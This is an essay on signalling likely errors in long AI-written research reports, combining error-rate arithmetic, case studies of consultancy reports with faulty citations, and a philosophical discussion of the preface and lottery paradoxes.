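# Signalling likely errors in long AI-generated reports

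## Why a mostly true report almost surely contains errors

A deep research report is a long, cited document that an AI system writes after searching the web or a library over many steps. It can run to dozens of pages and make several hundred factual claims, such as founding dates, prices, court decisions and study findings. Most of these may well be true, but with so many claims, a small error rate makes it almost certain that at least one is wrong. This holds even if the writer had good grounds for every claim. Readers should be told this in a form they can use, because a general warning to be careful is little help with a forty-page report.

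The arithmetic is simple. Imagine a report on the European ferry business that makes 300 checkable claims. Suppose that each claim is 98% likely to be true, and that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one claim makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. Two per cent of 300 is 6, so the expected number of false claims is six. For the report to contain no false claim at all, all 300 have to come out true, and the chance of that is

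0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0023,

or about 0.2%. Length does the damage:

| Checkable claims | Expected false claims | Chance that none is false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 50 | 1 | 36% |
| 100 | 2 | 13% |
| 300 | 6 | 0.2% |

The writer is equally careful in the first and last rows. Raising accuracy to 99% per claim would halve the errors, but the long report's chance of having none would rise only to about 5%. An even chance of having no errors would require about 99.77% accuracy per claim, and a 95% chance would require about 99.98%, or one false claim in nearly 6,000.

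The 98% is an illustrative round figure. Independence is also an assumption, which "Forecasting the number of errors in the whole report" tests. It is also odd for a writer to believe each of the 300 claims while believing that some are false. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, and the next section discusses it.

### Claims, confidence and calibration

Some terms need fixed meanings, because people use several of them loosely.

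- A *claim* is one statement in a report that someone can check and find true or false by itself. "The company began in 1987 and runs nine ships" holds two claims, since either half could be wrong alone.
- *Factual precision* is the share of a text's checkable claims that are true, or that a checker finds supported. If 294 of the 300 ferry claims are true, the report's factual precision is 98%.
- *Claim confidence* is the probability that a model or checker gives that one claim is true. A model might put 90% on the founding date and 70% on the nine ships.
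- *Claim-level calibration* is the match between confidence and truth for single claims. Of 1,000 claims to which a well-calibrated model gives 90%, about 900 are true.
- *Document-level calibration* is the match between a forecast about whole reports and what checking finds over many of them. If a model gives each of 200 reports a 5% chance of containing no false claim, about ten of the 200 should turn out to contain none.

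Good calibration on individual claims does not determine how likely a whole report is to be free of errors. Suppose two AI systems both write 300-claim reports and put 98% confidence on every claim. The first system's errors are independent and average about six per report, so a report has only a 0.2% chance of containing none. The second system gets 90% of its reports entirely right, but in each of the others it misreads a central source and makes 60 false claims. Over many reports, 2% of each system's claims are false, so both are perfectly calibrated on individual claims.

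Even the average of six can mislead, because calibration is measured over a large pool of claims, which can mix easy subjects with hard ones. Suppose a system assigns 98% confidence to every claim, and is right 99.5% of the time about history and 96.5% of the time about medicine, with equally many claims in each. It is perfectly calibrated over the pool, but a 300-claim medical report will contain ten or eleven false claims on average, and a historical one only one or two. A reader who knows only that the system is well calibrated on single claims can't tell which kind of report they have. Testing a system's forecasts about whole reports requires forecasting the *error count* (the number of false claims in one report) for many reports and comparing the forecasts with the actual counts.

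### Four ways to respond

A developer who accepts all this has roughly four things to try.

The easiest warning to add is a standing disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes", shown permanently under the text box. A person new to these systems may learn something from it once. But the same words appear under every report, however accurate, so they don't help readers decide which reports to trust more.

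A *notice* is a statement to the reader about the reliability of the whole report. For the ferry report, it might be, "This report makes about 300 checkable claims, and around six of them are probably false." Unlike the disclaimer, it would have to change if the report were worse. But it doesn't locate the errors, so a reader looking for them will check about 50 claims for each one found.

A *marked claim* is one that the writer visibly singles out as less certain than the rest, by a colour, a symbol or a phrase. Marks show readers where errors are likely, but they only work if confidence differs between claims. In the ferry report every claim has 98% confidence, so there is no reason to mark one rather than another. Before marking can help, the claims have to be sorted by a *verifier*, a person or program that judges whether evidence supports a claim.

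*Filtering* means deleting or weakening doubtful claims before the report reaches its reader. For example, "runs nine ships" is deleted or becomes "runs several ships". How well this works also depends almost entirely on the verifier. Without one, a writer who wanted better than even odds of an error-free ferry report would have to cut it from 300 claims to 34, and about 261 of the 266 deleted claims would be true. With a good verifier, far fewer true claims are lost, but some will still be deleted along with the false ones.

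A developer can combine filtering, a notice and marks on doubtful claims. A report with its worst claims filtered out still needs a notice about any errors the filter missed, and without marks, readers have to do all the searching for those errors themselves.

### The KPMG report

In October 2025 KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting and consulting firms, published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*. ("Agentic" AI carries out tasks over many steps instead of only answering questions.) It contained dozens of short case studies of organisations supposedly using AI agents on their customers' behalf. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026, after GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and faulty references, checked its citations. GPTZero reported in *Chasing the Hallucinations* that only five of the 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources.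 Another 28 referred to real sources but had paraphrased titles or other made-up details, and 12 were too vague or flawed to trace.

Those figures are about citations, and an invented citation is a different fault from a false claim. A citation is bad if nobody can find the source as described. A claim is false if the world is not as the writer said. GPTZero judged the references in one table and, in another, whether the best-matching source supported the claim beside it. Putting the two together, for the 33 citations that it could match to a source, gives this:

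| Verdict on the citation | Source supports the claim | Supports it in part | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exists (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucination (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

For six of the 16 "hallucinated" citations, the real source, once tracked down, supports the claim. One of these is a survey cited with the wrong title and author. Of the five citations that exist, only one fully supports its claim, though five is too few to conclude that the genuine citations were worse. The footnote on the Swiss bank UBS cites a real magazine article, but KPMG wrote that UBS "integrates AI agents across investment advisory, risk management and compliance monitoring", which the bank called "factually incorrect", according to the Financial Times article that appears on Swissinfo as *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*. Checking only whether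 each source exists would have passed the UBS footnote and rejected the survey citation.

An unsupported claim may still be true, since a company may use AI agents that its press release never mentions. For a few claims, the newspaper asked the organisations themselves. Besides UBS, Swiss Federal Railways said the statement about it was "not accurate", and Transport for London called the one about it "misleading", according to Swissinfo. NHS Greater Manchester said only that KPMG's account did not really align with the press release behind it, which concerned a lung cancer tool, so its reply leaves open whether the claim was true.

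A number can look suspicious without being wrong. KPMG cited "KPMG research" for the claim that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority, but another KPMG study from the same month put the figure at 71%. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* presents this as KPMG contradicting its own data. GPTZero, which pointed out the discrepancy, acknowledged that there might be an innocent explanation.

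Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the KPMG report was true. GPTZero wrote that around half of the claims resting on the 45 citations appeared to be fake or misattributed. This fits the table, where 14 of 33 matched sources gave no support and 21 of 33 gave less than full support. But all 45 citations belong to a single chapter on countries and regions, and the investigators did not try to check every claim even there, so "half" is not an estimate of the whole report's factual precision. They did find errors elsewhere. For example, KPMG credited the airline Emirates with a mobile chatbot called Sara, but Sara is a robot assistant and cannot change flights. The case also doesn't show how often such reports go wrong, because GPTZero looks into reports that its own search software has already picked out, and it has a product to sell.

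The cause is less certain than the headlines suggest. GPTZero suspects that someone at KPMG copied the results of an AI research tool without checking them, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. KPMG's statement, as City AM printed it, does not settle the cause. The firm said it had removed the report, was reviewing the circumstances of its publication, and expects staff to follow guidelines that include "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources".

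Readers had no warning for more than seven months between the report's publication and the outside check. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper repeated KPMG's findings, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing the report to their users. Then the whole report was taken down, including the claims whose sources checked out. Marking the doubtful case studies would have warned readers while keeping the sound claims available. In an honest notice on the front, KPMG would have had to admit that many of the case studies lacked support. It probably would not have published the report with that admission, which would also have been a good result.

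A quick check is less likely to find an error in a more accurate report. Anyone who had picked five of the 33 traceable citations in KPMG's report at random and read the sources would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one citation that did not support its claim. The ferry report has six false claims in 300, so five random checks have only about a 10% chance of finding one.

Counts of bad citations also depend heavily on definitions. The same investigators flagged 31 citations in three papers linked to the consultancy Accenture. Despite its headline, Tech Times' *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) cautioned that the 31 were not all proven to be nonexistent studies, because the definition also includes real publications cited with a wrong title, date or author. Accenture, responding about one of the three papers, blamed human error.

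The PwC case shows that the number of invented citations in a report may be a poor guide to the accuracy of its claims. A later instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* covers four reports by PwC Middle East. Only four citations across those reports met GPTZero's definition of a hallucinated citation, but the investigators listed nine claims that the cited sources did not support. One was that China had 13 million public charging points for electric cars, when the source gives 3.58 million. PwC also wrote that the governments of Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia use a PwC framework called "Citizen Pulse". None of the cited pages mentions it, though PwC's Australian firm did once run surveys under that name. PwC Middle East replied that it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations", according to eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False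 Citations in PwC Reports* (2026), but new citations would not correct a claim that is itself false.

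## The preface paradox: believing each claim and believing that some are false

Each of the 300 claims in the ferry report is 98% likely to be true, so its writer has good reason to believe each one, and even better reason to believe that some of them are false. These beliefs cannot all be correct, because if some of the claims are false, the writer is wrong to believe those claims. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether a rational person can knowingly hold such a set of beliefs. Much of the argument is about a harmless-sounding rule that lets people combine their separate beliefs into a single belief.

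### Makinson's argument

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) starts from the custom of academic authors thanking their colleagues and taking the blame for any mistakes that remain. Some go further and say outright that there are mistakes. Makinson's example was the mathematician R. L. Wilder, who told readers of a 1952 textbook that his colleagues were not to blame for "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein". The textbook's 1982 reprint has three pages of corrections, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*.

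Applied to the ferry report, with s₁ to s₃₀₀ standing for its claims, the argument goes like this:

1. The writer rationally believes s₁, rationally believes s₂, and so on up to s₃₀₀.
2. Readers found mistakes in the writer's earlier reports, though the writer had believed every claim in those too. So the writer rationally believes that at least one of s₁ to s₃₀₀ is false.
3. These 301 beliefs cannot all be true, and the writer knows it.
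4. A rational person does not hold beliefs that they know cannot all be true.

The four lines cannot all be true, because the first three describe a rational person doing what the fourth rules out. Makinson thought the author's conduct was "eminently rational", since the author has learnt from experience. He also gave an example that doesn't involve a book. A philosopher who says that all their present philosophical views are correct sounds rash, while one who expects some of them to turn out wrong sounds honest. But the honest philosopher's beliefs, including that expectation, cannot all be true either.

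So far the writer believes no contradiction. Each of the 301 beliefs, taken alone, could easily be true. A contradiction appears only with the help of *closure*, the principle that someone who rationally believes several claims may also believe their conjunction (the single statement that all of them are true) and whatever follows from it. With closure, the argument can continue:

5. From line 1, the writer may believe "s₁ and s₂ and ... and s₃₀₀".
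6. From lines 2 and 5, the writer may believe "all of s₁ to s₃₀₀ are true, and at least one of them is false".

Line 6 combines the belief from line 5 with its negation. This is a contradiction, and hardly anyone thinks it rational to believe one. The problem arises at line 5, where closure combines 300 beliefs that are each 98% likely to be true into one belief that is 0.2% likely to be true.

Makinson tentatively proposed distinguishing between whether each of a person's beliefs is rational and whether the whole set is. He argued that the example shows the first, and becomes a paradox only if someone mistakes that for the second. He admitted the "perhaps unwelcome" consequence that the author's beliefs, taken together, are not rational, and that the author would have to change some of them to make them so. Makinson didn't say which ones, and deciding that is the difficult part for someone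 who has to finish a report.

Makinson also distinguished his problem from an older one about remarks such as "there is a train at 10.15, but I could be wrong". That puzzle depends on the word "could". The author in Makinson's example says that there are mistakes, so analysing words like "may" and "might" won't resolve the preface paradox. A writer who says only that a report may contain errors avoids the paradox, but tells the reader much less.

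### The lottery

The philosopher Henry Kyburg raised a related paradox in 1961, slightly before Makinson's. It starts from a rule that permits belief in anything sufficiently probable. In the version in *Epistemic Paradoxes*, the rule requires a probability of at least 99%, and a lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket is 99% likely to lose, so the rule permits the belief, for each ticket, that it will lose. The rule also permits the belief that one of them will win. Applying closure to the first hundred beliefs gives "every ticket will lose", and applying it again gives "every ticket will lose and one of them will win".

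Kyburg concluded that we must give up either closure or the rule, because closure and any rule that permits belief short of certainty together produce a contradiction in a large enough lottery. But giving up the rule would not solve Makinson's problem, because the author in his example never uses one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that author reflects on past mistakes, imperfect fact-checking and the record of other authors.

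The evidence is also of a different kind. Before the draw, nothing distinguishes one ticket from another, and many people hesitate to say they *know* a given ticket will lose, however long the odds. They stop hesitating once they read the winning number in a newspaper, even though newspapers sometimes misprint numbers. The ferry claims are more like the newspaper case, because the writer has a source for the founding date and another for the size of the fleet.

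A more important difference for forecasting errors is that the lottery fixes the number of false beliefs in advance. Exactly one of the hundred is false, so each losing ticket makes the others slightly more likely to win, and once 99 have lost, the last is certain to win. The ferry report has no fixed number of errors. If its errors are independent, learning that 299 of its claims are true still leaves the last one 98% likely to be true. The report will probably have about six errors, might have twelve, and has a very small chance of having none, so the belief that it contains errors is a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

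### Giving up closure

Kyburg gave up closure. On his view, nobody should believe a statement that cannot be true, but a person may have a large set of beliefs that cannot all be true. Richard Foley defended a similar position in *Working Without a Net* (1993), and David Christensen did so at length in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004). Christensen argued that logic constrains how confident people should be but does not require their yes-or-no beliefs to be consistent or closed.

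The best reason to give up closure is that it would require the ferry writer to believe that the report is free of errors, when the odds against this are more than 400 to one and earlier reports, written with equal care, all contained some. The writer could avoid that conclusion by ceasing to believe some of the claims, but all 300 have the same support, so there is no reason to drop the claim about the founding date and keep the one about the fleet. The writer would also have to give up nearly everything they had found out before the remaining claims were likely to be free of errors.

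Critics reply that people discover their mistakes by noticing inconsistencies. A philosophical paradox is usually a handful of plausible statements that cannot all be true, and philosophers respond by looking for the false one. They would have no reason to look if it were fine to believe them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a sharper form of this objection. In the ferry example, the first 299 claims and the statement "at least one of the 300 claims is false" together entail that claim 300 is false. The writer accepts every premise of this valid argument but rejects its conclusion, and could construct a similar argument against each of the other 299 claims. Someone who can dismiss a valid argument from premises they accept seems to have given up on argument.

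The usual answer is that inconsistency is tolerable across hundreds of beliefs, but among three or four it is a sign that something has gone wrong. Foley made a similar point about proof by contradiction, which is forceful when the premises are few and loses its force as they multiply. Arithmetic supports this. If three claims are each 98% likely to be true, the chance that at least one is false is at most 6%. If the three contradicted one another, that chance would be 100%, so they can't all be 98% likely. At 98% each, it takes at least 50 claims to make an inconsistent set. If the ferry report gives a company nine ships on one page and eleven on another, its writer can't use the preface paradox as an excuse, because at least one of the figures deserves much less confidence than it got.

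Kyburg's other commitment, that nobody should believe a contradiction, is harder to keep. The encyclopedia describes a logic student who has to pick a hundred truths from a list that mixes tautologies (statements that cannot be false) with contradictions (statements that cannot be true). The student believes each answer but modestly also believes that at least one is wrong. If one *is* wrong, the student believes a contradiction, because the only falsehoods on the list are contradictions. If none is wrong, then "at least one of these answers is false" amounts to denying a string of tautologies, which is also a contradiction. Either way, the student believes a contradiction, and the argument doesn't use closure. Kyburg's followers could instead say that nobody should believe something they *recognise* as a contradiction. That seems fair, and the ferry writer doesn't need the change, since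 all 300 claims are about ordinary facts that could have been otherwise.

Recent work continues to support this side. Littlejohn (2024) defends the modest claim that, on at least one important notion of belief, a thinker can rationally hold beliefs while knowing that together they entail a contradiction. Makinson came round to a similar view in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, where he counts the possibility of rational inconsistent belief among the lessons of the two paradoxes. He also partly rehabilitates conjunction as a "lossy" rule. The word fits line 5, since each claim added to a conjunction can lower its probability.

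### Keeping beliefs consistent

Many philosophers think this gives up too much. *Dr. Truthlove* (Easwaran 2015) lists Dana Nelkin, Sharon Ryan, Igor Douven, and Timothy Williamson among those who answer the preface paradox by insisting on consistency. These philosophers have to explain which of the writer's beliefs is at fault.

John Pollock kept closure but treated lottery tickets differently from claims in a book. One ticket must win, so a reason to think ticket 1 will lose is also a reason to think one of the others will win. The same holds for every ticket. The hundred arguments are equally good and defeat one another, so nobody is justified in believing that any particular ticket will lose. Claims in a book do not compete in this way, so Pollock let the author keep believing them. Because he kept closure, the author must instead give up the preface's belief that some of them are false.

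This result is awkward because the belief in the preface is better supported than any of the individual claims. For the ferry writer, each claim has a 98% probability of being true, and the probability that some are false is 99.8%. Anyone defending a principle that keeps the 98% beliefs but rejects the 99.8% one needs to explain why probability is such a poor guide to what people should believe.

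Martin Smith offered an explanation in *Between Probability and Certainty* (2016). He argued that evidence justifies a belief when it would take a special explanation for the belief to be false given that evidence. He called this *normic support*. Suppose the ferry writer took a founding date from the company register. If the date is wrong, there must be an explanation, such as a clerk's slip or a misread digit. If ticket 57 wins the lottery, no special explanation is needed, because some ticket had to win. On this account, the writer may believe the founding date, but nobody may believe that ticket 57 will lose, even though the ticket's losing is more probable. The account also preserves closure, because if the conjunction of all 300 claims is false, at least one claim is false, and that would need explaining. In the abstract of "The Hardest Paradox for Closure" (2022), which appears in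 PhilArchive's *Results for 'The Preface Paradox'*, Smith treats the lottery and the preface as challenges that leave familiar ways of saving closure open.

Smith's account explains well why lottery beliefs feel different from beliefs that have a source. But it permits the ferry writer to believe that the report has no errors, even though the odds against that are more than 400 to one. A defender can say that belief and betting are separate, so the writer may believe the report is free of errors and still pay someone to check it. That position is coherent, but it also means that a reader deciding how far to rely on the report should ask about the writer's probabilities and ignore the writer's beliefs.

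A gentler way to keep consistency is to say that authors do not strictly believe everything in their books. Robert Stalnaker, in *Inquiry* (1984), used a broader notion of acceptance, which means treating a claim as true for some purpose and temporarily setting aside the possibility that it is false. While telling a story, a historian accepts all of it and may combine its parts freely. Afterwards, the same historian can admit that the story surely contains mistakes. Mark Kaplan, in *Decision Theory as Philosophy* (1996), asks what a person would put forward if they wanted an account that was both comprehensive and true. Someone can put forward such an account, and defend all of it, while thinking it very likely contains a mistake.

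This describes the act of writing rather well. The ferry writer, adding up fleets in chapter four, does not stop at each number to wonder whether it is right. But the reader wants to know what the writer thinks is true after finishing the report and stepping back from it. By then the writer has 300 well-supported opinions and a well-supported suspicion that some are false. If those opinions and that suspicion are beliefs, the paradox returns. Otherwise, the writer believes almost nothing in the report, which is an odd thing to say of someone who has just spent weeks checking it. Stalnaker and Kaplan could reply that degrees of confidence describe the writer's state of mind perfectly well at that point, leaving nothing for the word "belief" to describe.

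In *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, Clarke denies that preface writers have inconsistent beliefs, and Hannes Leitgeb has questioned whether publishing a text means asserting every sentence in it. The section "What a warning about errors can truthfully assert" covers both ideas.

### Letting degrees of belief do the work

Many people who first meet the paradox want to say that the writer is 98% sure of each claim and 99.8% sure that at least one is false, and that there is nothing more to explain. These degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability, so holding them all involves no contradiction. On this view, the puzzle arises from reducing degrees of confidence to "believe" and "don't believe".

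People still talk about belief, so a theory of confidence needs an account of it. The most common is the threshold view, or Lockean thesis, which holds that believing a claim means having at least a certain level of confidence in it, say 90%. On this view, the ferry writer believes all 300 claims and also believes that some are false. The view also shows where closure fails. If errors are independent, the conjunction of five claims has a probability of 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the writer believes it. The conjunction of six has a probability of 0.98⁶, or 88.6%, so the writer doesn't believe it. Each added claim lowers the probability slightly, and the sixth happens to take it below the threshold.

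In "The Preface, the Lottery, and the Logic of Belief" (1999), James Hawthorne and Luc Bovens used the paradoxes to work out how much a person's yes-or-no beliefs reveal about their threshold for belief. Suppose someone believes of each ticket in a 100-ticket lottery that it will lose, but doesn't believe this of the tickets in a ten-ticket lottery. Their threshold must lie between 90% and 99%. The same reasoning shows how large a set of beliefs has to be before it can be inconsistent without breaking the laws of probability.

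Easwaran sets out five problems for the wider theory behind the threshold view. It is unclear what a degree of confidence is. Some say it is a willingness to bet at certain odds, but people often have no settled willingness to do so. It is also unclear why confidence should obey the laws of probability, or how anyone could have a confidence of exactly 0.98 in a founding date. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and 90% looks arbitrary. Finally, a theory of ideally tidy opinions may not describe the untidy ones people actually have.

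Setting the threshold at 100%, so that belief means certainty, avoids an arbitrary choice. Closure then holds for any finite number of claims, because claims that are each certain are certain together. (Smith has pointed out that it fails for a lottery with infinitely many tickets.) But the ferry writer would then believe none of the 300 claims, and hardly anyone would believe what they read in a newspaper.

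Alex Worsnip argued in "Belief, Credence, and the Preface Paradox" (2016) that the problem for closure remains even if belief is not any sort of confidence. His argument assumes only, roughly, that a rational person may believe some things without being certain of them, and should not believe things that they are nearly sure are false. The only view that escapes his version of the problem is that belief is certainty, which he thinks is untenable. His conclusion seems right, because someone who is 99.8% confident that a report contains errors cannot reasonably believe that it contains none, whatever belief is.

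### Scoring beliefs for accuracy

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson give the most direct argument that inconsistent beliefs can be rational. They consider what someone who cared only about believing true things and avoiding false ones would believe.

Easwaran's Dr. Truthlove has exactly those tastes. She gains R points for every true belief and loses W points for every false one, and claims on which she has no belief score nothing. If a claim has probability p, then believing it has an expected score of

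R × p − W × (1 − p).

This is above zero when p is greater than W ÷ (R + W), so that fraction is her threshold. The threshold is no longer arbitrary, because it depends on how much worse she finds an error than a gap. If it is 90%, she considers a false belief nine times as bad as a true one is good.

Take R as 1 and W as 9, and score the ferry writer's opinions in the same way. Each claim is 98% likely to be true, so believing it has an expected score of 0.98 − 9 × 0.02, or 0.80. Believing all 300 gives 240. The belief that some claims are false is 99.77% likely to be true, and adds about 0.98. Here is how that compares with some alternatives:

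| What the writer believes | Can it all be true? | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 claims, and "some are false" | No | 240.98 |
| 299 of the claims, and "some of the 300 are false" | Yes | 240.18 |
| All 300 claims, with no view about errors | Yes | 240.00 |
| All 300 claims, and "none is false" | Yes | 231.02 |
| Only "some are false" | Yes | 0.98 |
| Nothing | Yes | 0 |

The inconsistent set has the highest expected score of any choice of beliefs about these 301 statements, because each belief raises the expected score by itself. The second row shows the way to become consistent that lowers the score least. The writer drops one claim, chosen at random, and loses less than a point. This is a strange solution, because if the other 299 claims are true and one of the 300 is false, the dropped claim must be the false one. A writer who respected closure would then have to believe that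 it is false, although it is still 98% likely to be true. A writer who respects closure and keeps all 300 claims ends up with the beliefs in the fourth row, which lower the expected score by nearly ten points.

Easwaran requires only that no other set of beliefs does at least as well in every possible case and better in some, so he does not rely on an average as a reason for believing anything. In the ferry report, giving up the belief that some claims are false would gain nine points if the report had no errors and lose one point if it had any, so neither policy is better in all cases. Expected scores are used to show that no other alternative beats the original beliefs in this way either, because a set that never did worse and sometimes did better would have a higher expected score, and none has.

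A person with consistent beliefs is sometimes certain to score worse than a person with inconsistent ones. Easwaran's simplest case has three equally likely possibilities, which could be the outcomes of a lottery with three tickets. Suppose a true belief adds 1 point and a false one subtracts 1.5. A cautious person, whose beliefs are consistent, believes only that one of the tickets will win, and scores 1. An incautious person also believes of each ticket that it will lose, which makes their beliefs inconsistent. Whichever ticket wins, the incautious person has three true beliefs and one false one, and scores 1.5.

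If a false belief loses Dr. Truthlove more points than a true one gains her, she should never believe both a claim and its denial, because the pair always loses points overall. She should also believe whatever follows from any *single* thing she believes. If she believes that a company runs nine ships but has no opinion on whether it runs more than five, she could swap the first belief for the second and never do worse. But she need not believe everything that follows from several of her beliefs combined.

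In *Round Table on Coherence (Part I)*, Fitelson uses a simpler measure, which counts how many of a person's judgments differ from those of someone omniscient. He says the paradoxes show a conflict between being consistent and believing what the evidence supports, and he thinks consistency is the wrong requirement. He wants to replace it with a weaker requirement, whereas some philosophers would drop such requirements altogether.

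Easwaran acknowledges that his points-based argument makes strong assumptions. In the basic version every claim counts equally, so a wrong founding date is as bad as a wrong death toll, though he later loosens this. Accuracy can also be used to argue against tolerating inconsistency. In *Getting Accurate about Knowledge*, Carter and Goldstein start from the principle that a person whose evidence becomes more accurate never knows less as a result. They show that, on this principle, nobody can be justified in believing claims that are inconsistent with one another. So the case for tolerating inconsistency depends on what exactly a person who cares about accuracy should want. For a report with hundreds of separate facts, Easwaran's answer seems more natural, since a reader gains from each true claim and loses from each false one.

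The score also depends on how errors cluster. The AI system described earlier also makes claims that are 98% likely to be true, but its errors all fall in one report out of ten. For that system, believing "some are false" would have an expected score of −8. It should believe all 300 claims and say nothing about errors, or at most mention a one-in-ten risk that something has gone badly wrong.

### Adams's bound

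If closure fails, a writer needs some other way to tell when it is safe to draw a conclusion from several claims. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, define the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. They state a theorem that the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. This is because a valid conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false.

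Suppose the ferry report says that three companies run nine, twelve and ten ships, and concludes that they run 31 between them. If each premise has a 2% chance of being false, the conclusion has at most a 6% chance of being false, whether or not the errors are independent. The writer can draw it with little worry, and a reader who doubts it has only three premises to check.

The theorem guarantees nothing, however, about a conclusion that rests on all 300 claims, because their uncertainties add up to 600% and no probability exceeds 100%. The guarantee runs out at 50 premises. Adams and Levine also prove a partial converse, which shows that this limit is not just a weakness of the theorem. When a conclusion needs every one of its premises, its uncertainty can be as large as the sum of theirs, or 100% if the sum is larger. For example, in a lottery with 50 tickets, each ticket is 98% likely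 to lose, but it is impossible for all of them to lose.

Logic alone therefore allows the probability that the whole ferry report is true to be anything from zero to 98%. It would be zero if every report of this kind contained an error, and 98% if the claims in a report were always either all true or all false. The figure of 0.2% assumes that errors are independent, which logic doesn't guarantee.

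Length alone does not make a conclusion unsafe, however. Adams and Levine describe a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. It would be rash to conclude that exactly 629 of them are, because that depends on every answer. But it seems quite reasonable to conclude that at least 600 are, since at least 30 of the 629 answers would have to be wrong for that to be false.

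Suppose each of the 629 answers is 98% likely to be right, so that the expected number of wrong answers is about 12.6. However the errors are correlated, the chance of 30 or more is at most 12.6 ÷ 30, or 42%, so "at least 600" is at least 58% likely to be true. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more falls below one in 10,000. The step from 58% to near certainty depends entirely on that assumption. The ferry writer can use the same method. "Most of the companies in this report raised their fares" can still be true if the report is wrong about a few companies, but those mistakes would make an exact total for the whole industry wrong. If most of the fares came from one bad source, though, the writer could not assume that the errors were independent, and so could not claim near certainty.

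## What a warning about errors can truthfully assert

Readers of a report can see what its writer asserts, but not what the writer believes, and they can hold the writer to those assertions. Asking about assertion also avoids the question of whether an AI system believes anything, since a company that publishes the system's report is responsible for it either way. If a company publishes the ferry report with a notice on the front admitting to errors, it needs to know what it has committed itself to and whether the notice undercuts the report's claims.

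### What publishing a report commits its author to

In "A Way Out of the Preface Paradox?" (2014), Hannes Leitgeb proposed that someone who publishes a great many statements asserts only that the vast majority of them are true, and expresses no stronger belief than that. The author can then admit in the preface that the text contains mistakes without contradicting it. The admission would be a contradiction on the more obvious view, that the author asserts every claim and therefore asserts that they are all true.

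Cevolani (2017), in *Fallibilism, verisimilitude, and the Preface Paradox*, spells out the proposal. Of *m* statements, the author asserts that at least *k* are true, where *k* is a little smaller than *m*. The right *k* varies with the context, and the author need not state it. But it makes a great difference to whether the author is right. For the ferry report, if errors are independent:

| What the author asserts | Chance that it is true |
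|---|---|
| All 300 claims are true | 0.2% |
| At least 299 are true | 1.7% |
| At least 294 are true | 61% |
| At least 290 are true | 96% |
| At least 285 are true | 99.96% |

The proposal seems right for Leitgeb's own example, a laboratory that publishes a database of experimental results. It works less well for a report that people consult for single facts. "At least 290 are true" does not entail any particular claim, so an author who asserted nothing stronger would not be committed to the founding date or the nine ships. KPMG could have told UBS that it had asserted only that most of its case studies were accurate, but I doubt any bank would accept that reply. Leitgeb exempts single assertions in everyday conversation, but a reader who looks up one figure in a report treats it much like such an assertion.

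Cevolani objects that "at least *k* are true" conveys too little about the subject. On Cevolani's account, the author does assert all 300 claims together, as the best available approximation to the truth, and uses the preface to remind readers that they are only an approximation. People accept false theories because they, too, approximate the truth well. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it is closer to the whole truth than the statement that planets orbit the sun, which is true but much less informative.

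For a report made up of separate facts, Cevolani measures this closeness, called *verisimilitude* or *truthlikeness*, as

(true claims − φ × false claims) ÷ *n*,

where *n* is the number of basic facts about the subject and φ is the penalty for a falsehood. Cevolani proves that an author maximises the expected value by including exactly the claims whose probability is above φ ÷ (φ + 1), or above 50% if that is higher. With φ at 9 the threshold is 90%, the same as Dr. Truthlove's, and every ferry claim passes. But Dr. Truthlove would also believe that some of the claims are false, whereas Cevolani's author rejects that statement even while having good reason to think it true.

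Cevolani expects most readers to be uncomfortable with the idea of believing something they are fairly sure is false. Lissia and Sprenger (2024), in *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox*, list the idea among the "more radical" responses to the paradox. Cevolani and Schurz (2017), in *Probability, approximate truth, and truthlikeness*, combine it with probability and approximate truth, and argue that this improves on Leitgeb's solution. But the difference between avoiding falsehood and capturing truth does matter for reports. Cutting the ferry report to 34 claims would give it an even chance of containing no errors, but with φ at 9 it would lose almost nine-tenths of its expected truthlikeness.

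This is good advice about what to include in a report, but it makes a poor warning. If each of the 300 claims were only 91% likely to be true, the author would still include them all and could still honestly call the report a best approximation, but would expect 27 errors instead of six. Leitgeb's "at least *k*" is a more useful warning, provided that the author states *k*. It seems better to say that an author is responsible for each claim separately, and to put Leitgeb's statement in the notice.

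### Whether the notice takes the claims back

If a publisher answers for each claim in a report, it might seem to withdraw them all by admitting that some are false. Kim points out in *This paper surely contains some errors* that people who say they were wrong about something have usually changed their minds about it. A job applicant who hands in a form and says it probably contains errors gives the reader reason to ask why they didn't fix them.

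Kim thinks authors avoid this by writing that errors are "bound to be" there or, like Makinson's imagined author, that there will "inevitably" be some. According to Kim, speakers use such words to refer to evidence that they expect to exist but don't have. In Kim's example, a physics student, Bill, says that *surely* quantum mechanics is false, because some phenomenon is bound to turn up that it can't explain. Bill could not drop the "surely", since he doesn't have such a phenomenon. Kim concludes that authors are in the same position, and that it would not be rational for them to believe that their books contain errors.

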